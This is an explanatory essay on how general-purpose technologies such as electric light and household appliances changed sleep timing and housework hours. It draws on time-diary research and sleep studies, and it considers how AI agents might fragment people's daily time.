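# How general-purpose technologies changed the rhythm of daily life, and what to watch with AI

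## General-purpose technologies and the measurement of daily time

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions wherever people adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, and steam power and computing are on nearly every list. Economists mainly study how these technologies affect output and wages, but they also change when people go to bed, how long a household spends on cooking and laundry, who does that work, and whether anyone is home to eat at six.

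Artificial intelligence may also be a general-purpose technology. The form that matters most for daily time is the AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, including while its user does something else. If agents change how people spend their days, records of daily time use should show the change, provided someone keeps the right records and knows what to look for. Knowing what to look for requires some economic history, because electricity's effects took decades to appear, and some vocabulary for describing a day.

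The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology in 1995 by three properties. It is used in many sectors, it can keep improving for a long time, and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the core technology makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Their example, which David and Wright (1999) quote in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, is the electric motor in the factory. The motor cut energy costs, and its flexible power also allowed better factory designs, which brought further gains. The third property probably matters most for daily life. For a motor to change how a household does laundry, somebody has to build a washing machine around it, the household has to buy one, and then the household's weekly routine has to change.

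Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle how it will affect people's evenings. One set of criteria in the literature yields a list that ranges from the waterwheel to the laser and includes the factory system, and David and Wright "begin to worry that the concept may be getting out of hand". The comparison with electricity is useful mainly because electricity's delayed effects are well studied.

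### Why the effects of electrification came late

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the delay famous in a 1990 article that compared the dynamo with the computer. The light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive. The newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites these figures from David's article. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) puts the motors' share at about 78 percent in 1929, some 45 years after their first use in factories.

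The design of steam-powered factories slowed the switch to electricity. In these factories, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. Devine describes a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories used "group drive", with one motor for each cluster of machines, and finally "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Only unit drive eliminated the shafts, which let owners put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of production. But this required a new plant, and replacing an old one that still worked was not worth the cost. David and Wright give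 this as the main reason for the slow pace of adoption before the 1920s. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than one percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than five percent a year.

Besides technology, David and Wright point to cheaper power from regional utilities and the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more per hour, in real terms, than a decade earlier. Factory-level evidence is recent. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, corporations switched more readily than partnerships or sole owners, and a nearby hydropower plant helped only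 within about 30 kilometres. Old investments, limited access to finance and the limited reach of the grid therefore all held adoption back. Damron also found that factories did not use their new flexibility to run night shifts, which shows that a technology can make a new schedule possible for years without anyone adopting it.

Farm homes got electricity later than factories did. Only 10 percent of American farms had it by 1930, so a survey of farm families in the 1920s would have found that electricity had little effect on the average day. That finding would have been accurate at the time, but it would not have shown what to expect by the 1950s. Early measurements of AI's effects call for the same caution. Some causes of delay are weaker now because people can use AI through devices and networks they already have, but they may well still need to reorganize work around it.

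### Five properties of a daily rhythm

"Daily rhythm" here means how long people spend on each activity, at what hour they do it, how many separate stretches they split it into, and who they do it with. All of these can be measured.

- Duration is the number of minutes a person spends on an activity in a day. Averages need care, because they mix how many people do something with how long they take over it. Philip Converse, in the encyclopedia entry *Time Budgets*, observes that average working time outside the home was longer in the Soviet Union than in the United States mostly because more Soviet women had jobs.
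- Timing is the clock hours at which the activity happens. For a population, the natural measure is the share of people doing it at each moment of the day.
- Fragmentation is how often other activities break up a stretch of one activity. One can count the stretches, or take the length of the longest.
- Synchrony is the overlap between people: the minutes in which two of them eat, sleep or have free time at once.
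- Division is the share of household production that each member does. Household production means the unpaid work that provides for a household, such as cooking, cleaning, shopping and care.

*Analysing the temporal organization of daily life* (2006), which draws on interviews with 27 people, also lists duration and synchronization, but its other items are periodicity, sequence and tempo. This report includes division because a technology can move work from one member of a household to another without changing the total.

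Most published tables give only the total time spent on each activity, not when people do it or how they divide it up. In an invented example, Maria and Daniel share a flat and both work from home. Each sleeps for eight hours, does eight hours of paid work and two of housework, spends two on meals and washing, and has four hours free. Maria sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., works from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., does housework until 6 p.m., has dinner, and is free from 7 p.m. until bedtime. Daniel sleeps from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. He works in four stretches, the last from 9:30 p.m. to 11:30 p.m., and fits the housework into four half-hours around them.

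| | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work, minutes | 480 | 480 |
| Housework, minutes | 120 | 120 |
| Free time, minutes | 240 | 240 |
| Stretches of paid work | 1 | 4 |
| Longest stretch of paid work, minutes | 480 | 180 |
| Longest stretch of free time, minutes | 240 | 120 |
| Paid work after 9 p.m., minutes | 0 | 120 |

Maria and Daniel do equal amounts of housework, and their daily totals are identical. Yet they never eat at the same time, and they share only two of their four free hours. If a new technology moved a million people from Maria's kind of day to Daniel's, average minutes would not change. Converse had noticed that real people with similar totals may organise the day into large blocks, or may start and stop activities often, by choice or because something interrupts them.

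### Time diaries and where they came from

Researchers can measure all this with a time diary, a record of everything a person did over one day, in order, with start and end times. In the European design that Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez (2025) describe in *Time Use Diary Design for Our Times*, each row covers ten minutes. The columns record what the person was mainly doing (the primary activity), anything else they were doing at the same time (the secondary activity), where they were and who was with them. An episode is a period in which nothing in any column changes. The number of rows an activity fills gives its duration, their position gives its timing, and the number of separate stretches gives its fragmentation. Synchrony and division are harder to measure because they involve other people. The column for who was present helps, but a pair of diaries for the same day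 is better evidence. Nelson Foote and Rolf Meyersohn were already collecting such pairs from husbands and wives by the early 1960s.

*The need for time-use diary (TUD) data* traces time-use diaries to small studies of particular groups in the 1910s, including Maud Pember Reeves's 1913 work on working-class women in London. In 1924, Stanislav Strumilin ran a study of Moscow workers to aid economic planning, which Converse calls the first large-scale study of complete 24-hour days.

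The Purnell Act of 1925 provided federal money for research on rural homes, and the Bureau of Home Economics, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), began a study called "The Present Use of Time by Homemakers". According to the USDA's history of the project, the bureau wanted to find out whether appliances and electricity were directly related to the time homemakers spent on cooking, cleaning and raising children. More than 2,000 homemakers kept records for seven days each. Hildegarde Kneeland, whose report the USDA quotes, put their average at slightly over 51 hours of homemaking a week. Most of them were middle-class farm and village women in touch with college extension services, so the figure does not describe the whole country. Researchers can still analyse the around 7,000 days of diaries that survive.

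Serious comparison of time use between countries began in the 1960s, when the Hungarian sociologist Alexander Szalai directed surveys that used the same method in twelve countries, with UNESCO's support. The project combined diary design from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe with data processing from the West (*Historical development of the MTUS*). In the American survey, interviewers visited more than 1,200 people and left each a diary to fill in the next day, with columns for company, place and simultaneous activities (National Research Council, *Time-Use Measurement and Research*, 2000). In *The Situation of Women in the Light of Contemporary Time-Budget Research* (1975), Szalai wrote that researchers had once cared mostly about amounts of time, but now often cared as much about timing, frequency and place.

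### The 24-hour budget

Incomes differ, but everybody has 1440 minutes a day. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the minutes a person gives to each primary activity, then

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ = 1440,

and any changes between one day and another must cancel out:

Δt₁ + Δt₂ + … + Δtₙ = 0.

Thirty minutes less of housework means thirty minutes more of something else.

In Szalai's results for the twelve countries, employed men spent 10.6 hours per workday on paid work, housework and childcare combined, and employed women spent 11.6. Men had 3.5 hours of free time and women 2.5. That leaves 9.9 hours for both groups for sleep, meals and other personal needs, so the women's extra hour of work is matched by one hour less of free time.

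The identity also makes causes hard to separate. *Your best day*, a 2022 paper on an app for health research, gives the example of someone who sleeps more and studies less. If an outcome then changes, either the added sleep or the lost study could be responsible. The sum also covers only primary activities, so secondary activities can grow without displacing anything. In a 2023 British survey, Sullivan and colleagues found that including childcare done as a secondary activity raised the headline figure from 30 minutes a day to just over an hour. An AI assistant that lets people shop while they cook could change their day considerably without changing the primary totals.

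Measuring the effect of a labour-saving technology therefore requires finding out where the saved time went. Sometimes people spend it on more of the same activity. If a machine halves the time for a load of laundry and the household then washes twice as often, total laundry time stays the same. Economists call such extra use rebound. Sometimes the work moves to another member of the household, which only a time diary from each member would reveal. In paid work, an employee with fixed hours who finishes a report in half the time is still at work, so the diary still shows eight hours.

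AI agents add a complication that chatbots mostly do not. A chatbot answers while its user sits there, so using one occupies a person much as a telephone call does. An agent works while the user is away. Its working time comes out of nobody's 1440 minutes, but it needs instructions beforehand and checking afterwards, and those do. (Many products now do both, and the distinction that matters for time use is whether the person has to stay.)

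Suppose that planning a family trip takes an hour by hand and half an hour with a chatbot, in one sitting either way. With an agent, the user spends five minutes writing instructions, then goes to cook. Forty minutes later, the user spends ten minutes checking the result, finds a wrong date and sends it back, and later spends another five checking the corrected version. The user's own time has fallen to twenty minutes, but it is split into three pieces. The timing of the last two depends on when the agent finishes, and at least one interrupts dinner. If the user stays to watch the agent work, most of the saving disappears. Someone in the household still has to remember that the trip needs planning, know what to ask for, and notice the wrong date. This is part of the mental load, the planning, remembering and arranging that keep a household running, and the agent may leave much of it with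 whoever did it before.

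## Electric light and the timing of sleep

Sleep takes up about a third of the day's 1440 minutes, and electric light gave people far more choice about when to start it. Electric light seems to move sleep later in most places where researchers have looked, but it shortens sleep only in some of them. The usual account is that cheap light made evenings usable, evening light delayed the body clock, and people went to bed later but still got up at the same hour, so they slept less. The evidence is good for most of these steps and weakest for the last one, the loss of sleep.

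### How light became cheap

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how long people at different dates had to work to buy the same amount of light. He measured light in lumen-hours. A lamp that gives out 100 lumens for ten hours supplies 1,000 lumen-hours. A candle gives 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so it takes 77 hours to supply that much light. A 60-watt incandescent bulb, at 860 lumens, takes 70 minutes. Nordhaus had no prices for the distant past, so he tested wood fires and oil lamps with a light meter. The first column below gives his estimates, as Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reports them. The second scales them up to a modern evening's light, defined here as four hours of a 60-watt bulb.

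| | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours | Work needed for a modern evening's light |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistory | 58 hours | 200 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

People in 1800 didn't buy that much light for an ordinary evening. Burning a single candle for four hours cost about 17 minutes' wages and left most of the room dark.

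Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) uses the history of lighting to criticise price statistics, which it estimates overstate the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The timing of the fall in price matters more for daily life. The labour price of light, meaning the work time needed to buy a given amount, fell about 25-fold during the nineteenth century. Very few American homes had electric lighting by the end of the century, so gas and better oil lamps must account for most of that fall. Electric lighting then drove a further fall of roughly 1,800-fold in the twentieth century.

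People responded by using more light, an extreme case of rebound. British consumption rose from 1,100 lumen-hours per person in 1800 to 13 million in 2000, according to Our World in Data. If these are annual totals, the 1800 figure equals about 15 minutes of candlelight a night, and the 2000 figure equals a 60-watt bulb burning for 41 hours a day. The 2000 figure presumably includes lighting in streets, shops and offices.

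### What evening light does to the body

Cheap light can delay bedtime by giving people something to do after dark. Horacio de la Iglesia, a biologist at the University of Washington, lived for a while between two Argentine communities, one without electricity. He told Inside Science, in *Turning Lights On Changes Sleep Patterns* (2015), that it was remarkable to watch the sun go down and think "there is nothing else I can do".

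Light also acts on the body directly. *Access to electric light is associated with delays of the dim light melatonin onset* (Casiraghi, Plano and colleagues, 2020) describes two processes that together determine when a person falls asleep. One is sleep pressure, which builds the longer someone stays awake. The other is a master clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, which sets the hours when the body is ready to sleep, more or less regardless of when it last woke. Nerves from the retina keep this clock in step with day and night. In the evening the body starts releasing melatonin, a hormone that marks the beginning of the biological night.

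Evening light interferes with this by immediately suppressing melatonin and by delaying the body clock, so that the biological night also begins later on following days. Bluish, short-wavelength light has a particularly strong effect, and people exposed to it also take longer to fall asleep, according to the review *The Co-Evolution of Sleep and Diet* (2026). Researchers have produced these delays in laboratories while holding other conditions steady, so there is little doubt that light causes them. The delays may be larger or smaller in ordinary homes.

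Whether a later bedtime costs any sleep depends on the morning. If a person falls asleep at time s and wakes at time r, the night's sleep period is L = r − s, and any change in it is

ΔL = Δr − Δs.

If electric light makes people fall asleep an hour later and an alarm clock fixes when they wake, they lose an hour of sleep. If they can wake later too, they may lose none. *The effects of self-selected light-dark cycles and social constraints on human sleep* (2017), a modelling paper, describes the resulting weekly pattern in industrial countries, where people sleep too little on workdays, then sleep later and longer on free days to make up for it. Researchers call this mismatch "social jet-lag".

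### Two Toba/Qom communities

The Toba/Qom, an indigenous people of the Chaco in northern Argentina, lived entirely by hunting and gathering until two or three generations ago. In the 1990s some moved to the outskirts of Ingeniero Juárez, a town of 10,000 people, where they now have electric light at home and in the street at all hours. Others stayed near Vaca Perdida, a settlement of about 300 people some 50 kilometres to the north, and have no electric light. *Electric Light Means Later Bedtimes* (Weintraub, 2015) reports that the two groups share their ancestry, eat similar food and still hold family parties together.

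*Access to Electric Light Is Associated with Shorter Sleep Duration* (de la Iglesia, Fernández-Duque and colleagues, 2015) used wrist recorders to track people in both communities for a week in summer and a week in winter. The recorders log movement, and a long period of stillness usually means the wearer is asleep. Participants also kept sleep diaries, which the team used to check the recordings.

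In summer, people with electricity slept 43 minutes (±21) less a day than their relatives without it, because they fell asleep later and got up at about the same time. De la Iglesia and colleagues call this difference only "a tendency", and if the ±21 is a standard error, as it appears to be, the data barely rule out a difference of zero. The winter result is firmer, at 56 minutes (±17) less, again because people with electricity fell asleep later. Both communities slept longer in winter than in summer.

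Bedtimes in the community with electricity were later and also varied much more from person to person than in the community without it. The houses with electricity had, as de la Iglesia put it, "one light bulb per room".

The reason the rising time stayed fixed is less obvious. Neither community used alarm clocks, and when Casiraghi and colleagues returned to collect saliva samples, none of the participants above school age had a job. Both groups still woke around sunrise. A later bedtime can therefore shorten sleep even when no job sets the waking time, at least among people who wake around dawn.

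An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the people with electric light also live on the edge of a town. Jamie Zeitzer, a Stanford sleep researcher who was not involved in the study, told Weintraub that he was not fully convinced that light itself was decisive, because people who can see at night can also read or play a game. Casiraghi and colleagues measured melatonin to test whether the body clock itself had changed.

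The researchers enrolled 62 people, 30 with electricity and 32 without, and took eight or nine hourly saliva samples from each through the afternoon and evening. People in the town group gave their later samples in light below 10 lux, because brighter light would have suppressed melatonin. The researchers then calculated when each person's melatonin first rose above a threshold, set at the average of that person's baseline readings plus two standard deviations. This moment, the dim-light melatonin onset, is the standard marker of the body clock's phase. After discarding incomplete, poor and outlying samples, they had data from 39 people.

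In winter, melatonin rose 61 minutes later in the community with electricity than in the one without (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 102 minutes). In spring, when daylight lasts longer and lamps matter less, there was no clear difference, with melatonin rising an estimated 11 minutes earlier in the community with electricity. Among people without electricity, melatonin rose at the same time relative to dusk in both seasons.

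The seasonal pattern is the study's best evidence that light was the cause. The gap between the communities changed by 72 minutes between spring and winter, and features of town life that delay the body clock equally all year can't account for that change. This resembles a difference-in-differences analysis, which normally compares the change over time in a group that received a technology with the change in a group that did not. However, habits that differ between the communities only on winter evenings could still contribute, and the winter result comes from six people with electricity and seven without. When the team repeated the procedure on five participants' samples, the calculated onsets differed by 25 minutes on average.

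Zeitzer's objection also still partly holds. If the two communities' body clocks agree when days are long, a delayed clock probably doesn't explain why people with electricity fell asleep later in summer. They may just have had more to do. Electricity plays a role either way, but dimmer or warmer bulbs would help only with its effect on the body clock.

No one recorded either community's sleep before the move to town, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. Families who chose to leave may also have differed from those who stayed. Visits between relatives, which can last several weeks, would tend to make any real effect look smaller.

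### Later sleep is more common than shorter sleep

Other comparisons between neighbours show the same delay, but the amount of sleep lost varies. For *Sleep patterns in Amazon rubber tappers with and without electric light*, Moreno, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) gave questionnaires to 340 Brazilian rubber tappers. The table compares those with and without electric light at home.

| | Bedtime | Rising time | Sleep |
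|---|---|---|---|
| Workdays | 40 minutes later | About the same | 30 minutes less |
| Days off | 38 minutes later | 19 minutes later | About 24 minutes less |

On days off, the tappers with electric light made up about half of the delay by getting up later. The tappers reported their own sleep. Moreno and colleagues also did not decide who got electricity, so better-off households may be over-represented among those who had it.

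*Comparison between an African town and a neighbouring village* (Beale, Pedrazzoli and colleagues, 2017) found that townspeople in Mozambique slept later than villagers but for no less time. Villagers slept more restlessly. They were also more likely to sleep on woven mats on the floor, shared rooms with more people, and did more physical work during the day. Places that get electricity often get better beds too, so comparing places mixes the effects of the two.

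Comparisons of places with and without electricity also mix in the effects of clocks and jobs. Pilz, Levandovski and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep and light exposure across different levels of urbanisation in Brazilian communities*, studied Quilombola communities, whose founders included people who had escaped slavery. Fewer than 10 percent of people in the community without electricity had regular work schedules, compared with more than half in the least isolated one. Nobody used an alarm clock in the community without electricity or in another that had had it for only two years. In the communities where alarm clocks were used, people who used them slept less than their neighbours who didn't. Alarm clocks may therefore contribute as much as electric light to shorter nights in electrified places.

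### Sleep in societies without electricity

In *Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies*, Yetish, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) measured sleep among the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who live without electric light. Participants wore wrist recorders for 6 to 28 days and averaged between 5.7 and 7.1 hours of sleep a night, near the low end for industrial societies. If electric light had greatly reduced how long people sleep, these groups should sleep much more than people in cities.

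These people fell asleep 3.3 hours after sunset on average, even though their small fires gave so little light that the recorders never registered more than 5 lux at night. People could evidently use the evening for some purposes before they had lamps. The Toba/Qom without electricity, by contrast, fell asleep at about the end of twilight, so there is no single "natural" bedtime that industrial societies have departed from.

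Yetish and colleagues suspect that temperature matters as well as light. People slept while the air was cooling and woke near the coldest point of the day. In summer the Tsimane woke well before sunrise while the San woke an hour after it, although their days were almost equally long. The San's mornings were about 6°C cooler. When people slept less, it was mostly because they had fallen asleep later, which does fit part of the usual account. In every San and Tsimane participant, the time of falling asleep varied more than the time of waking.

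Samson and McKinnon (2025), in *Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment?*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. They combined 54 studies covering 5,101 people in 21 countries, all of which measured sleep with wrist recorders or in a sleep laboratory. After adjustment for age, sex and country, people in industrial societies slept about 45 minutes longer than people in non-industrial societies. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 86 minutes), and only ten of the populations were non-industrial.

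They also compared how regular people's rhythms were, using a "circadian function index" with data from 866 people. The index averages three scores between 0 and 1: how similar the pattern of rest and activity is from day to day, how little it is interrupted from hour to hour, and how much activity differs between the busiest and quietest hours. Non-industrial populations averaged 0.70 and industrial ones 0.63, so the industrial populations had weaker rhythms even though they slept longer. However, the groups overlap heavily, and the non-industrial average comes from only 93 people.

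These comparisons don't isolate the effect of electric light, because three of the ten non-industrial populations had access to the grid, and industrial populations also have mattresses, heating, indoor work and jobs with fixed hours. Samson and McKinnon attribute the longer sleep to safer and better-regulated places to sleep, and suggest that the same buildings weaken the body clock by shutting out daylight and changes in temperature. Consistent with this, the Toba/Qom recordings showed that people without electricity got more light during the day, probably because they spent more time outdoors.

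### Why the findings conflict less than they seem to

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The Toba/Qom without electricity had nightly sleep bouts of slightly over eight hours. A bout appears to run from falling asleep to finally waking, including brief wakings. The comparable figure from Yetish and colleagues is the sleep period, which averaged 6.9 to 8.5 hours, rather than the 5.7 to 7.1 hours that people actually spent asleep. By this measure, the Toba/Qom fall inside the range of the other three societies.

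Time in bed probably matters too. Samson and McKinnon estimate that people are asleep for 74 percent of their time in bed in non-industrial societies and 88 percent in industrial ones. Dividing average sleep (6.4 and 7.1 hours) by these shares gives about 8.7 and 8.1 hours in bed. These results are rough because only 38 of the 54 studies reported the share. But they suggest that people in industrial societies could be going to bed later, spending less time there, and still sleeping more. A time diary that recorded only when people went to bed and got up would rank the two groups in the opposite order from a wrist recorder.

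Electric light probably changes the timing of sleep fairly reliably and may make it less regular, while its effect on duration probably depends on what else changes. Among the Toba/Qom, who wake at dawn with or without electricity, a later bedtime means less sleep. In the Mozambican town, people slept later but not less. Sleep duration can change even in countries that have long had electric light everywhere. Samson and McKinnon cite British time diaries in which people slept 43 minutes more than in the 1970s because they went to bed earlier.

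The findings on timing also have exceptions. Samson and McKinnon mention farming communities with electricity whose rhythms closely resemble those of people without it. Casiraghi and colleagues cite a study of adolescents that found school schedules affected the body clock but found no effect of electricity.

### Did people once sleep in two parts?

A. Roger Ekirch, a historian at Virginia Tech, argues that artificial light and industrial life also changed the usual night's sleep from two stretches to one. In *Reflections on 'Have we lost sleep?'* (2024), he restates his 2001 claim that most people in pre-industrial Europe went to bed between 9 and 10 p.m., woke from a "first sleep" at about midnight or later, stayed awake for up to an hour or so, and then took a "second sleep" until around dawn. They used the interval to pray, talk, smoke or have sex. In his account, sleeping straight through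 the night became normal only during the nineteenth century.

His evidence is about two thousand references in diaries, court records, letters, novels and medical books. Most are passing mentions, which he takes as a sign that readers needed no explanation. The medical references are the hardest to dismiss, because at least eighteen English and French medical texts from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries recommend taking pills and potions after the first sleep, which implies that patients were awake then. The physician Laurent Joubert wrote in the sixteenth century that tired labourers had sex after their first sleep, and enjoyed it more then.

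In *Have we lost sleep?*, Boyce (2023) doubts that sleeping this way was the general rule, though he does not deny that some people did. "First" and "second" may sometimes have meant only "early" and "late". Gabriele Schichta, who studied medieval German literature, told Boyce that she had found several mentions of a first sleep but none of a second, and no waking interval between them apart from religious observance. In a *Response to* Ekirch's *Reflections* (2024), Boyce adds that quotations which look clear on their own can become ambiguous in context, so collecting more short ones will not settle the matter. He seems right about how common the pattern was. The references show that "first sleep" was a familiar phrase and that some people were awake after it, but they cannot show what share of the population woke on a given night, or for how long.

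Experiments have not decided the question either. In 1993 Thomas Wehr and colleagues kept 16 young adults, 15 of them men, in darkness for 14 hours a night over four weeks. Their sleep generally broke into two or more pieces. Boyce objects that the participants lay alone in a windowless room, with no music or exercise, and that nobody in early modern England had 14-hour nights all year. He also points to a 2013 study in which Kenneth Wright and colleagues took eight people camping for two weeks in summer, with only firelight after dark. Their body clocks shifted, but their sleep did not split in two. Ekirch replies that two weeks is too short, since Wehr's participants needed several weeks before their sleep split. Wright's campers also had little more than nine hours of darkness a night, compared with 14 in Wehr's experiment.

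Night length might also explain the field recordings. Yetish and colleagues found no regular long periods of waking at night among the Hadza, San or Tsimane, who all live in the tropics. They suggest that two-part sleep, if Europeans had it, was a response to the long winter nights of higher latitudes, and that electric light and heating brought conditions closer to those of the tropics again. A study in Madagascar, also in the tropics, fits this explanation less well. Samson, Manus and colleagues recorded 21 people for a total of 292 days in a farming community without electricity (*Segmented sleep in a nonelectric, small‐scale agricultural society in Madagascar*, 2017). Ekirch quotes a description of their sleep pattern as "strikingly similar" to the one he reported. Most of the Toba/Qom slept through the night, but those without electricity sometimes woke for a while on moonlit nights.

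Wrist recorders may also miss some periods of waking. They register movement, so a person who lies awake without moving for half an hour can look asleep. The 2016 review *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* calls for better ways to detect split sleep before anyone treats such recordings as evidence against it.

The light bulb does not fit the chronology well. Ekirch now places the change from two sleeps to one in the nineteenth century, later than he first thought, and describes it as slow and uneven. He considers it mostly complete by the late 1800s, when hardly any home had electricity. If cheaper light did cause the change, most of that light came from gas and oil. Ekirch also points to cultural effects of the Industrial Revolution, which cannot be separated from the effects of the lamps using his documents.

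## Household appliances and the hours of housework

Homes usually used electricity first for light, and appliances came soon after. In the United States, about a quarter of homes had electricity in 1917, and about four-fifths of nonfarm homes had it by 1930. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) cites a 1929 survey of 100 Ford workers, of whom 98 had electric irons at home and 49 had washing machines. Appliances made many chores faster, but American housewives spent about as many hours on housework in 1965 as in the 1920s.

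Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American in 1974, compared diaries that farm and town women had kept for a USDA project from the 1920s onward with a national survey from 1965. Women without jobs did as much housework as their mothers and grandmothers had, while women with jobs did less. Vanek also noticed, as several of the original researchers had, that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

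Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), which she summarised in the *Invention & Technology* article *Less Work For Mother?*, argued that machines made housework less exhausting and let one woman do what had once taken several people, but households used the gain to live better instead of working less. Average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s, a housewife with an automatic washer and dryer did about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

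Cowan separates the time housework takes from the effort, which time diaries don't record, and the two don't always rise and fall together. One early home economist strapped a device for measuring metabolism to a student's back and found that cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner took more energy than using a hard broom, though it also left the carpet cleaner. Later vacuum cleaners were easier to push, and few people who have scrubbed sheets by hand would want to go back to it, so appliances could be useful even if the hours of housework stayed constant.

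### Ramey's estimates for the twentieth century

Many economists believed that housework had fallen steeply, because Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives did about 42 fewer hours a week in 1966 than in 1900. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey 2008) traced his figures to two sources. One was a survey of 60 Pennsylvania families from 1912–14, in which housewives did 56 hours a week and servants and relatives did another 46. Lebergott had used the table that combined everyone's hours. The other source was the activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, whose numbers were assumptions for a hypothetical example.

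Ramey then made her own estimates. The national surveys begin in 1965, and the older diaries came mostly from farm and middle-class women, so she had to work out what the older diaries implied for the country as a whole. She used a study of Oregon homemakers by Maud Wilson from 1926–27. The individual records no longer exist, but Wilson had published averages for many groups of women, sorted by where they lived and how old their children were. From 25 of these groups, covering 442 women, Ramey estimated this equation:

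weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is one to five) + 6.1 (if the woman had eight years of school or less).

Ramey applied the equation to census averages for married women without jobs, decade by decade. It estimates 58.0 hours of housework a week for 1900 and 52.5 for 1960. The 1965 survey found 51.8, close to the 1960 estimate even though the equation has no term for appliances. She also ran the test in reverse. An equation based on the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's women, who recorded 52.7.

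These checks are good evidence that housewives' hours were stable between the 1920s and 1965. The fall between 1900 and the 1920s is less certain, because no comparable diaries exist for 1900. The equation gives a higher figure for 1900 only because women then had more children and less schooling. The estimate falls by 5.5 hours between 1900 and 1960, and schooling accounts for nearly four of those hours. For 1900, Ramey had to assume that 95 percent of these women had eight years of school or less.

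For other groups the early evidence is thinner. The figures for married women with jobs rest on studies of 69 women in the 1930s and 53 in 1952. For men before 1920, Ramey projected back the two to three hours a week that wives in the 1920s had recorded for their husbands. Her main results, in hours a week, are these:

| | 1900 | 1965 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women without jobs, 18–64 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
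| All women, 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| All men, 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Women and men, 18–64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 23.2 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

Ramey finds that women aged 18 to 64 did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and that the figure fell by about another 12 hours by 2005. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century. Averaged across the whole population, housework rose by about two hours a week.

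Most of the later fall in women's housework came between 1965 and 1975. Married women without jobs did seven hours less a week in 1975 than in 1965, even after Ramey adjusted for their families and schooling. About three of those hours came from laundry and clothing care, and two from cooking and washing up. Ramey wonders whether polyester, dishwashers and frozen dinners saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes, and leaves the question open.

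Women's average housework fell by 12 hours after 1965 partly because more women took jobs, and women with jobs do much less housework. The growing share of women with jobs would have lowered the average by about six hours even if employed women and other women had each kept to their 1965 hours. This calculation does not show whether appliances helped women take those jobs.

The totals also depend on what counts as housework. Ramey counts unpaid work that a household could pay someone else to do, including cooking, cleaning, care of clothes, shopping, household management, the travel these require, and the physical care and supervision of children. Ramey excludes gardening, playing with children, and the hours of paid servants, which count as market work. Counting play with children would add half an hour to housewives' 1965 total and 2.2 hours to their 2005 total. Leaving out care for people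 in other households would lower the 2005 total by 1.8 hours.

Because the surveys sorted activities differently, Ramey used two smaller ones to check whether their results were comparable. A 1968 study in Syracuse, New York, used the categories of the 1920s and found 56 hours a week, close to the 55.2 that her 1965 equation predicts. A 1998 survey that used the 1985 categories gave a result between those of 1985 and 2003, as expected if the newer surveys are comparable. The remaining differences could shift an estimate by a couple of hours, which is too little to hide a fall as large as Lebergott's but as much as the entire rise per person.

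### The arithmetic of rebound

The hours a household spends on a chore equal the quantity it does multiplied by the time each unit takes:

H = Q × h.

Suppose a machine cuts the time per wash by 60 percent, and the household then does three times as many washes. It now spends 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as many hours on washing, an increase of 20 percent. Its hours would have stayed the same if it had done two and a half times as many washes.

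The general condition depends on an elasticity, which measures how strongly the quantity responds to the time cost. If each 1 percent cut in time per wash leads to about η percent more washing, then Q is proportional to h^(−η), and

H is proportional to h^(1−η).

A faster machine reduces total hours when η is below 1, leaves them unchanged when η is exactly 1, and increases them when η is above 1. In the example, η is about 1.2. Cowan's laundry figures imply a value near 1, because the load grew tenfold while the hours stayed roughly the same, so the time per pound fell by about 90 percent. This estimate is rough because her weights and hours come from different decades.

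Quicker washing may not explain all of that extra laundry. People may also wash more because they are richer and own more clothes, or because they have learned that dirt spreads disease. These changes would have raised Q even without better machines, and we cannot distinguish them from rebound using total hours alone.

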